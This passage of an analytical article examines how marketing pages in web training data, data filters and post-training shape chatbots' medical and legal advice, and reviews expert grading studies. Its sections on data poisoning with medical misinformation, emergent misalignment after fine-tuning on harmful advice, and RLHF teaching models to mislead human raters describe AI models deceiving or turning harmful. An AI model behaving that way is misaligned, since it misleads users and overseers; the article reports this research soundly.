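| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Before this filtering, product pages, organisations' news and spam made up 17.1% of the text, and academic writing and knowledge articles made up 6.3%. FineWeb-Edu's filter cut the first group to 7.2% and raised the second to 24.9%, while DCLM's cut the first to 4.8% and raised the second to 11.8%. These figures do not fit a simple version of the averaging claim, in which a model learns from the web's advertising in proportion to its volume.

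A law firm's article about whiplash could fall into several categories. "Organisations' own news" includes company blog posts, so the DCLM filter, which cut that category by more than 80%, may have removed many such articles. But the same article could count as a list, a set of frequently asked questions or a personal blog post, depending on how it was written. The classifiers use only a page's text and address, so they might even label it a knowledge article, a format meant for neutral writing from a moderated platform or reputable source. The share of question-and-answer pages roughly doubled under DCLM, as one would expect if the filter favours pages that resemble a chatbot's answers.

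Wettig and colleagues do not report what share of the health or law text is marketing. They found that topic and format were nearly independent across the whole corpus. If that held for health, the three commercial formats would make up about a sixth of health text before the quality filters, but this is a rough guess, and health could easily be an exception. The law figures are also harder to interpret because "crime and law" includes policing, while litigation belongs under "finance and business" in the labelling instructions. Advice on suing after a crash may therefore not be in the law total.

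The two audits also differ on law. In one, filters based on Wikipedia favored law sites, while in the other, the share of crime and law text fell by about 30% under FineWeb-Edu and barely changed under DCLM. Different definitions of "law" and different filters may each explain part of this. Selecting text for educational value would probably leave a different amount of law-firm prose than selecting it for resemblance to Wikipedia.

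Developers have a reason to reduce advertising in training data even if they aren't trying to improve a chatbot's advice, because doing so may raise test scores. Wettig and colleagues estimated which mixture of web text would give the best results on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. Their estimate raised academic writing to 16.8% of the text, health to 14.0%, and crime and law to 5.7%, and reduced spam to zero. The estimate came from 512 very small models and is sensitive to noise, but a laboratory that tuned its training data to such tests would still tend to add expert text. Training experiments can show how much this changes a chatbot's answers.

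None of these categories measures whether a page is accurate, and Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not capture factual errors. Finding out whether filters make the advice in a corpus better or worse would require rating clinics' and law firms' pages for accuracy, then comparing the pages the filters keep with those they remove.

### The law sites in C4

The Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI ranked the roughly 15 million websites in the C4 corpus by the number of tokens each supplied. In 2023 LawSites, a blog about legal technology, looked up legal sites in the ranking. FindLaw's collection of cases and codes ranked 23rd, Justia's collection of US law 75th, Cornell University's Legal Information Institute 300th, and the American Bar Association's site 8,266th.

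FindLaw and Justia, which both rank high, are commercial companies that serve the legal profession. Their top-ranked sections mainly hold court opinions and statutes rather than marketing, though laypeople would struggle to use these texts as advice.

The list doesn't give the combined share of the smaller sites. LawSites ranked 63,769th, with 290,000 tokens, or 0.0002% of the corpus. Ten thousand law firms with sites of that size would supply about 2% of the text in C4 without any of them appearing near the top. The searches also relied on words such as "law" and "court", so they would miss a firm named only after its partners. C4 is a snapshot from April 2019, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a guide to current models.

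### What the crawlers miss

The sites of legal research companies ranked much lower on the same list, with LexisNexis at 21,045th, Thomson Reuters at 175,911th and Bloomberg Law at 11,209,960th. Much of what their customers pay for is behind a login, so C4's text from these sites probably includes a lot of promotion for the databases. Court opinions are available elsewhere for free, but it is harder to find the commentary that explains them or the tools that warn a lawyer when a later court has overruled a case. A model trained on free opinions could learn a rule from one decision without learning that the rule no longer applies.

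Training data still includes text from sites with some kind of paywall. Longpre and colleagues estimate that such sites supplied 4.1% of the tokens in C4 and 10.8% of those in Dolma, and many of these sites also publish free pages. Developers can also add expert text from outside the web crawl, as Olmo 3's developers did with academic PDFs.

Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay away, usually by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Longpre and colleagues found that sites that fully barred at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers held about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites accounted for much of this rise, and nearly 45% of the tokens from news sites in this group were restricted. If crawlers respect these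 files, the researchers expect new corpora to shift from news and forums towards organisations' sites and online shops.

Reputable publishers seem more likely than unreliable ones to opt out of AI crawling. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23% in September 2023.

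That study covered only news, and the pattern may not carry over to medicine or law, but the incentives there are similar. A publisher that sells articles has a reason to block crawlers, because a chatbot could give the articles away, while a clinic that wants patients has a reason to let crawlers in. Public health agencies also want people to read their advice, so blocking wouldn't necessarily leave only pages from businesses seeking customers in the training data.

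Developers often combine recent crawls with ones from years earlier, so the training data may still include the 2022 version of a journal that blocked crawlers in 2024. A model could then learn about an outdated treatment from a respected source and about the current one mainly from clinics that offer it.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

These audits cover open corpora. Commercial developers do not publish their current training mixtures in comparable detail, but their raw material overlaps with that of the open corpora. Burns cites the Mozilla Foundation's finding that 64% of the 47 language models it examined used filtered Common Crawl data, which supplied over 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names Common Crawl as a source for that model and describes its other public datasets only by type. Outsiders cannot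 tell which filters OpenAI applied, and the choice of filter made a large difference in both audits.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers must list the top 10% of the domain names from which they took text. For a corpus the size of C4, that would be about 1.5 million names. The list would include sites ranked far below LawSites, so researchers could count many individual firms and clinics.

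The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. By early December the lab had found 80 public summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists grades for most of them. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. A few developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias, earned an A or better on both, so detailed disclosure is possible.

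Anthropic's (2026) summary for Claude Opus 5 is one of the vaguer ones. It gives the collection period as March 2024 to July 2026 and describes the crawled material as most forms of publicly available online data. Anthropic also states that its crawler respects paywalls, but this doesn't cover data collected by other crawlers. AIAL points to a 2025 report in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had ignored paywalls.

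Even a full list of websites would leave out some of the training text. The EU template includes a question about whether a developer licensed content from rights holders, and licensed medical journals or legal commentary could supply much of the expert text that open crawls lack. Developers also train on synthetic text, which is written by a model. OpenAI confirms that it does so in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111*. If a developer has a model turn web pages into clean explanations, a clinic's claims can enter the corpus without the clinic's name or address, and an audit that sorts pages by website would miss them.

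## What happens when the training data are changed

Researchers can count the marketing pages in a corpus by auditing it, but to find out how those pages affect a model's answers, they have to change the text and train the model again. Repeatedly retraining a leading chatbot would be too expensive, so most of these experiments use models with a few million to a few billion parameters (also called weights). Few use legal or medical text. The experiments are better evidence about how training works than about how often a chatbot gives bad advice.

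### How often a fact appears

Models answer a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents mention the fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, matched trivia questions to documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 matching documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. The matching was rough, as only a third of the 300 matched documents the team sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

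People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. To test directly whether the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the C4 corpus, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did significantly worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

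Larger models recalled more facts, but their recall of rare facts improved slowly with size. The team extended the trend and estimated that a model would need 10^15 parameters (in their introduction) or 10^18 (in their later analysis) to do well on rare facts. Both figures now look too pessimistic. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how much information they stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times. They estimated that, at two bits per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. If a model can't recall an obscure filing deadline, the likely reason is that few pages state it, not that the model lacks the capacity to store it.

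Retrieval helps most with rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy was highest on the rarest facts, where it is usually lowest. But a chatbot has to find the passage itself.

Developers can also repeat their best text, but this works only up to a point. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed web pages with about 120 million tokens of either Wikipedia articles or abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They looked for the mixture that trained a model to best predict unseen text from Wikipedia or PubMed, respectively. The best share of the scarce text was high in short training runs but fell sharply in longer ones, where keeping the same share would have meant repeating the text many times. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial with a sixteenth of the full training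 budget overestimated the best share by 85 percentage points for Wikipedia and 70 for PubMed. Shrinking the scarce dataset along with the budget, so that the trial repeated each document as often as the full run would, cut these errors to 10 and 15 points. A laboratory that relied on ordinary small trials could therefore overestimate how much repeating a limited set of medical abstracts would help.

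In these experiments, frequency mostly means how often the corpus supports the right answer. The results show that models poorly learn facts that rarely appear in the corpus, which is part of the averaging claim, but not what a model does when common text contradicts rare text.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Experiments with false text seem to give conflicting results. Peng and Jin found that GPT-2 lost surprisingly little performance when half of its target tokens were random. But *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) added a very small amount of medical misinformation to a model's training data. The model then produced more harmful medical statements, while its scores on standard language tests stayed the same. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications,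 Part II*, a 2026 review, concludes that developers should not treat test scores as their main sign of safety.

Much of the difference probably comes from whether the errors are consistent. Peng and Jin tested this in a model that sorts photographs into ten classes. They gave some of the training pictures wrong labels, either at random or by always replacing the correct class with the next one on the list. The table shows how often the trained model labelled new pictures correctly.

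| Share of wrong labels | Random errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

Consistent errors did no more damage than random ones until they came close to outnumbering the correct labels. When half the labels are wrong, random errors are spread across nine wrong classes, so each wrong label is on under 6% of the pictures, far fewer than the correct one. Consistent errors all go to one class, making that wrong label as common as the correct one.

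During training, each example pushes the model's weights in some direction. In one test, Peng and Jin measured how similar these pushes were, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. Pushes from correct examples had an average similarity of 0.52 to each other. Pushes from randomly corrupted examples had a similarity of about zero to each other and to the correct ones, so they largely cancelled out. When half the examples were corrupt, the combined push from the correct ones was about three times as strong as the noise in batches of four, and nearly four times as strong in batches of eight. False statements that agree with each other would push in a shared direction, so larger batches wouldn't cancel them.

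Experiments on text give a similar result. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability and split the rest among all the possible wrong ones. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability against random errors, but 49% against the false rule, so in the second case it did not favor the correct solution. Models with up to three billion parameters behaved similarly.

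The preference for truth was small even against random errors, and on this corpus it was absent in the smaller models. The type of error made more difference to the models' answers. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most likely solutions to new problems, the one trained with random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained with the false rule got 35.5%. As in the voting examples, random errors were divided among different wrong answers rather than concentrated on one.

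Krestnikov also varied how common the false rule was. When 60% of the solutions followed it, the model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, the figure rose to 90%. This is probably the best experimental support for the averaging claim, because the model usually ranked the more common of two consistent answers higher, whether or not it was true.

An error may not have to be identical everywhere to rival the correct answer. In another test, the wrong answer varied from problem to problem, but it depended on one visible digit in the problem. Models could learn that pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to about 44%. That was still higher than the share for the particular wrong answer used in the corpus, and the drop may partly reflect lower confidence overall. Models slightly favored the correct answer over one consistent false rule, which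 altered only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for that.

These results suggest looking at marketing's share of the text on each question rather than its share of the whole corpus. One part in 100,000 of a trillion-token corpus is ten million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. Those articles would hardly matter if they were spread across every subject, but if they all made the same claim about one treatment that few other pages discuss, they could easily be most of the text about it. That may be why medical misinformation can do harm even when it is a tiny share of the corpus.

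### Popular posts and weaker reasoning

Training text can also do harm without containing any particular falsehood. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four existing models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters extra pretraining on Twitter posts. The "junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares combined, while the control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, replies or shares. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. All the models then received the same brief instruction training, in which they learned to imitate example answers.

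One of the models, Llama 3 8B, answered 77.2% of a set of hard school science questions correctly before the extra pretraining. Afterwards it scored 72.1% when trained on only control posts, 69.3% on an even mixture, and 57.2% on only junk. The most common fault was answering without reasoning first. The model also became more likely to follow harmful instructions.

The team then separated the effects of popularity and length. Popular posts lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with unpopular ones, while short posts lowered it by 10.0 points compared with long ones. Length had a larger effect than popularity on following harmful instructions. Popularity here means attention from readers, not frequency, which is what matters for the averaging claim. The result is more relevant to filters that select pages by upvotes, such as OpenAI's for GPT-2, although a link upvoted on Reddit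 is not much like a viral post.

Sorting the same posts by quality gave a milder result. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled posts as junk if they were superficial or sensational. Training on nothing but those posts lowered the science score to 67.7%, but replacing a fifth of them with better posts brought it back to 77.6%. None of these scores measures whether a model repeats false medical claims, so the study is weak evidence about advice.

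### Telling the model where a page came from

A model would have less trouble with mixed text if it could tell good sources from bad ones. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by filling seven eighths of the training tokens with useless biographies of 100 million invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely to learn. The model still met each useful fact 100 times, but the amount of useful knowledge it stored fell by as much as a factor of 20. Adding one special token before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. With the token and 300 exposures to each fact, the loss disappeared.

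The model received no instruction that the token marked useful text. It could learn this because information after the token appeared again, so retaining it improved later predictions. But repeated information is not necessarily true, and every biography in the experiment was fictional.

When the other seven eighths of the training data was repetitive junk, describing only 1,000 people over and over, the model learned the useful facts as well as before. Much marketing text is probably more like this, since many firms make the same few claims in different words. Such pages may take up little of a model's capacity and leave it able to learn what specialists wrote, but its answers can still repeat the marketing claims instead because they appear more often.

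Real web pages already have a label, the name of the site. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each page's site name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. It scored only one percentage point higher than an ordinary model trained on the same 160 billion tokens, and the team ran each experiment once. Models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters all improved.

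The researchers could also use site names to exert some control over the answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no site name in the prompt, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. This fits the source mixture, in which naming a source raises its weight. The customised site names they tried across their tests made almost no difference to an ordinary model, so typing the name of a respected hospital into a chatbot may not have the same effect.

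Replacing every site name with a meaningless string of characters worked just as well as using the real names, so the labels helped by showing which pages came from the same site, not by identifying a site as respectable, as the name Wikipedia might. Labelling only the biggest sites helped less, which suggests that small sites' names are useful too. Gao and colleagues did not examine what happens to these distinctions in post-training, when a chatbot is trained to answer in a uniform voice.

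Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, tested whether models learn which labels to trust. They gave already trained models further training on definitions of made-up names, such as a string of letters that stood for Cleopatra. One random label marked definitions that fitted the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and another marked definitions that did not. They then trained the models on new definitions with the same two labels. When questioned about the new names, the models relied more on definitions with the label that had been reliable before.

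That result is encouraging because it means a model can use a source's record to weigh claims it can't check. But the models treated a source as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. If most pages about a treatment come from clinics that sell it, a clinic's page would seem more reliable than a sceptical review. This kind of learning would protect a model better from isolated cranks than from an industry that makes the same claim everywhere.

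### Bad medical advice that spreads to other subjects

Experiments in post-training give more direct evidence that models distinguish between different kinds of author. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned open chat models on examples of harmful medical advice. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, up to about 40% of the time. Training on risky financial advice or dangerous extreme-sports advice had similar effects, and the problem appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

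If training only replaced correct medical facts with false ones, a model's answers on other subjects should have stayed the same. The source mixture may explain why they changed. A model can fit the new examples by changing its predictions about thousands of separate medical questions, or by giving more weight to a kind of author who harms people. The second is probably the smaller change, and it affects every subject such an author might write about.

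In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on wrong advice in single fields, including health and law, and it became harmful in other fields too. They then broke the model's internal activity down into recurring patterns. One pattern that grew stronger after the fine-tuning had been most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the model before fine-tuning produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Other patterns that grew stronger were related to sarcasm and satire, which suggests that the model has more than a single scale from good to bad.

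The evidence for separate representations is good, but it applies more to malicious characters than to marketers. The training examples gave plainly bad advice, whereas a clinic's page may be accurate about anatomy and misleading only about who needs the operation. A model might have no distinct representation of that kind of author, or might group clinics with doctors because they use the same vocabulary. None of these experiments used marketing copy, so they can't show whether either is true.

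Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to return the altered GPT-4o to normal behaviour. The model had evidently kept its ability to answer well, and the earlier training had changed how readily it used that ability.

### What expert examples and ratings can change

A small number of expert-written examples can greatly improve a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) started with Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used a few dozen example answers prepared with clinicians to train a short numerical prefix that went in front of each question, and left the model's weights unchanged. A panel of clinicians judged that about 62% of the model's long answers agreed with the scientific consensus without the prefix, and about 93% with it. The share they considered potentially harmful fell from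 about 30% to 6%, close to the figure for answers written by clinicians.

A few dozen examples can't have taught the model much medicine. It must already have learned most of it from its training text, along with everything else in that text. Part of the improvement may have been in style and completeness, since Flan-PaLM's earlier training had prepared it for short test answers. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the averaging claim, in which pretraining loses the expert answer in the average.

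Post-training is less effective at restoring abilities that bad text has weakened. Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model trained only on junk posts by training it further on up to 50,000 example answers, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. Its score on the science questions remained 17.3 points below the original model's. Extra pretraining on ordinary web text helped even less. The example answers were general-purpose rather than expert, and better material might have helped more.

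Ratings depend on what the raters can detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human preferences, then asked people with limited time to judge the models' answers to difficult reading and programming tasks. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The same could happen when people without medical training rate medical answers.

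Expert raters should catch more errors, but they may not remove every bias that sellers introduce into web text. A doctor has little reason to approve a false claim about a drug dose. The crash claim is harder because the experts most likely to rate the answer are lawyers. They may sincerely believe that most people should consult a lawyer, and an answer that says so also looks cautious. Training on expert ratings could therefore reinforce the advice that law firms' pages already give on this question.

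## How experts grade medical and legal answers

Researchers also test finished chatbots by asking them questions and having doctors or lawyers grade the answers. No patient or client has to describe the problem or decide whether to believe the reply, so the grades mainly reflect what the model can supply, not how well laypeople do when they use it. Published error rates range from nearly zero to half of all answers, and differences between the tests explain much of that range.

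### Why error rates for health answers differ so much

The best-known bad result comes from an audit that the journal BMJ Open published in April 2026. In February 2025, the researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each subject graded the answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly steer a layperson towards an ineffective treatment, or cause harm if the person followed it without professional guidance. The experts judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

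The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the figures. In HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice*, the lead author, Tiller, defends the approach by pointing out that someone who already believes raw milk is beneficial will word the question accordingly. That is a fair point, and the source mixture gives a reason to expect bad answers to such questions, because a believer's wording gives more weight to pages that other believers wrote. But many health questions aren't loaded like this, so the audit doesn't show that half of everyday answers are bad.

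Open questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. They typically called for a list, while closed questions often had a single correct answer. Chatbots asked for a list may add weak entries once they run out of well-supported ones, though the audit did not test this.

Results also varied by subject. CIDRAP gives each subject a z-score, which measures how far its grades were from those expected if the subject made no difference. Negative scores mean fewer problems, and a score beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. The z-scores were −2.57 for vaccines, −2.12 for cancer, +1.25 for stem cells, +3.74 for athletic performance and +4.35 for nutrition.

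The chatbots in the audit were more than a year out of date when it was published. A November 2026 test had better results. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, researchers asked four chatbots 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors, and none of the answers met the definition of potentially harmful advice. With so few questions, a chatbot could avoid errors by luck. One that makes an error in 20% of its answers would still answer all 11 questions without one about 9% of the time.

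Chatbots remain weak on diet. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, published in August 2026, five chatbots answered 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, and each gave some potentially harmful advice. The researchers think chatbots have difficulty recognising when an ordinary question about food has become a clinical one, as it can for people in vulnerable groups.

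The same answers can look better or worse depending on the grading scale. Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots from 2024 on 222 patient questions. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that graders in that test found 43.2% of the answers from Llama, Meta's model, "problematic" but only 13% "unsafe". For Claude, the figures were 21.6% and 5%. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on automatic grading, cites only the "unsafe" rates, which make the chatbots look less harmful.

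The most favourable result comes from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which compared model answers with answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users of ChatGPT had at the time, above those written by physicians. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when it needed to. OpenAI was testing its own product, and answers that are better than a physician's can still contain errors. Still, the wrist-injury test, which OpenAI did not run, found no errors from ChatGPT 5.5, so the improvement since early 2025 is probably real.

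Tests also differ in whether the chatbots searched the web. The BMJ Open researchers partly blamed the chatbots' default behavior of predicting likely words without looking anything up. Many chatbots now search before they answer, but searching doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perplexity, primarily a search tool, made no errors about the wrist injury, but Copilot, which can also search, made errors in four of its 11 answers.

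### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Graders often look for mistakes in what a chatbot wrote. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) also counted what it should have written but left out. They took 100 cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for written advice, and changed details to protect the patients' privacy. For each case they compiled a long list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians then rated every item from 1 (clearly inappropriate) to 9 (clearly appropriate).

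A model makes an error if it recommends something rated 3 or less or leaves out something rated 7 or more. The team counts an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed that the potential harm was severe.

The mid-2026 version of the study covers 20 general models, including GPT-5.5, and four clinical tools that search medical literature. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a plan to do nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system was therefore safer than doing nothing, but this comparison is less relevant to a patient who could have seen a specialist.

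The overall score shows why omissions matter so much. It combines precision, the share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for one action of each kind, and a model recommends the mild and moderate ones and nothing else. Its precision is 100%, because it suggested nothing wrong, but its recall is (1 + 8)/(1 + 8 + 24), or 27%. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

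F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.27 / 1.27 ≈ 0.43

Every sentence of that answer would survive a fact-check.

In one published case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, suggested going ahead with preventive medication and a slower infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist before giving any more, and referring her urgently to an allergist. A study of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have given a misleading picture of the advice available by mid-2026.

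These rates probably overstate how often a chatbot's advice would cause severe harm in practice. The automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. General models also did better when the prompt asked for a complete plan, so some omissions came from brevity rather than lack of knowledge. The cases were difficult enough that one doctor consulted another, and none was a patient's own question. However, all the models did worse when the team added irrelevant details to the cases, and patients' questions are full of them.

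Wu and colleagues also had models review each other's answers. Review by a different company's model worked better than self-review, by 2.6 percentage points on average. Models apparently don't all leave out the same things, though a shared bias would be harder to catch this way.

Users have little chance of noticing an omission. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction, with no sign to the patient that anything is missing. DeLucia and colleagues tested whether language models could find such gaps in answers that clinicians had already assessed. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the best model would score the complete one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was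 incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For example, a clinician objected that an answer on exercise in pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's stated reason was a lack of warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

That result casts some doubt on tests in which a language model judges completeness unaided. NOHARM's grader had an easier task because physicians had already listed what mattered, and it only had to match each answer to their list. It agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

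HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, also uses lists that physicians wrote, with a language model checking each answer against them. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 cases from clinicians' chats. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives these scores from spring 2026:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
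| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference, a similar site. According to the site, Anthropic and OpenAI score this test differently, so the figures in their own reports aren't comparable.

DeLucia and colleagues checked the "ideal" answers for 1,281 conversations in the original HealthBench against the test's own criteria. In 77% of the conversations, the ideal answer met less than three quarters of the criteria, so a score of 60 does not mean that 40% of the answers are wrong. The scores are useful for comparing systems, but a patient can learn little from them about the chance that a particular answer is dangerous.

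### Whether curated sources are the cure

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital and medical school in New York. They compared two tools built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models won all three rounds. The clinical tools answer from carefully chosen medical literature, so they should have done better if marketing pages in the training data or search results were the main problem.

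The first round used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The second round used 500 items from HealthBench. The general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0% on these, and the clinical tools scored just over 60%.

However, both sets of questions are public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) recounts that peer reviewers raised this problem and that the team added a third round with 100 questions physicians had asked at work. Each answer went to three of twelve clinicians, who graded it without knowing which system had written it. The clinicians again preferred the general models. They rated the clinical tools about the same as the AI summaries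 in Google's search results, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study, alleging contaminated test questions and an undisclosed conflict of interest. UpToDate said that the sample was too small and that others could not reproduce the test. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that the third round was among the more compelling parts, but she added that clinicians' overall rankings would favour the more fluent and conversational general models.

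Two other tests from the same summer had the opposite result: NOHARM and the one reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

| | *Nature Medicine*, third round | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues (NOHARM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the questions | Physicians' questions to a general model | Physicians' questions to OpenEvidence | Primary care doctors' questions to specialists |
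| Number | 100 | 620 | 100, plus 1,000 variants |
| Grading | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | A language model, using physicians' ratings |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20, including GPT-5.5 |
| Winner | General models | Clinical tool | Clinical tools |

Feng and colleagues showed physicians two answers side by side and asked which was better. They scored each system by subtracting the share of comparisons it lost from the share it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's highest score, +38.8 points, was for source quality.

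This test has weaknesses too. OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys, and Spichak reports that it paid the physicians. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who did not. Its lead was also smaller on questions from HealthBench, falling to 14.1 points for accuracy. Answer length also affected the grades. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system led on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's poor result may therefore reflect the length of its answers as well as their accuracy.

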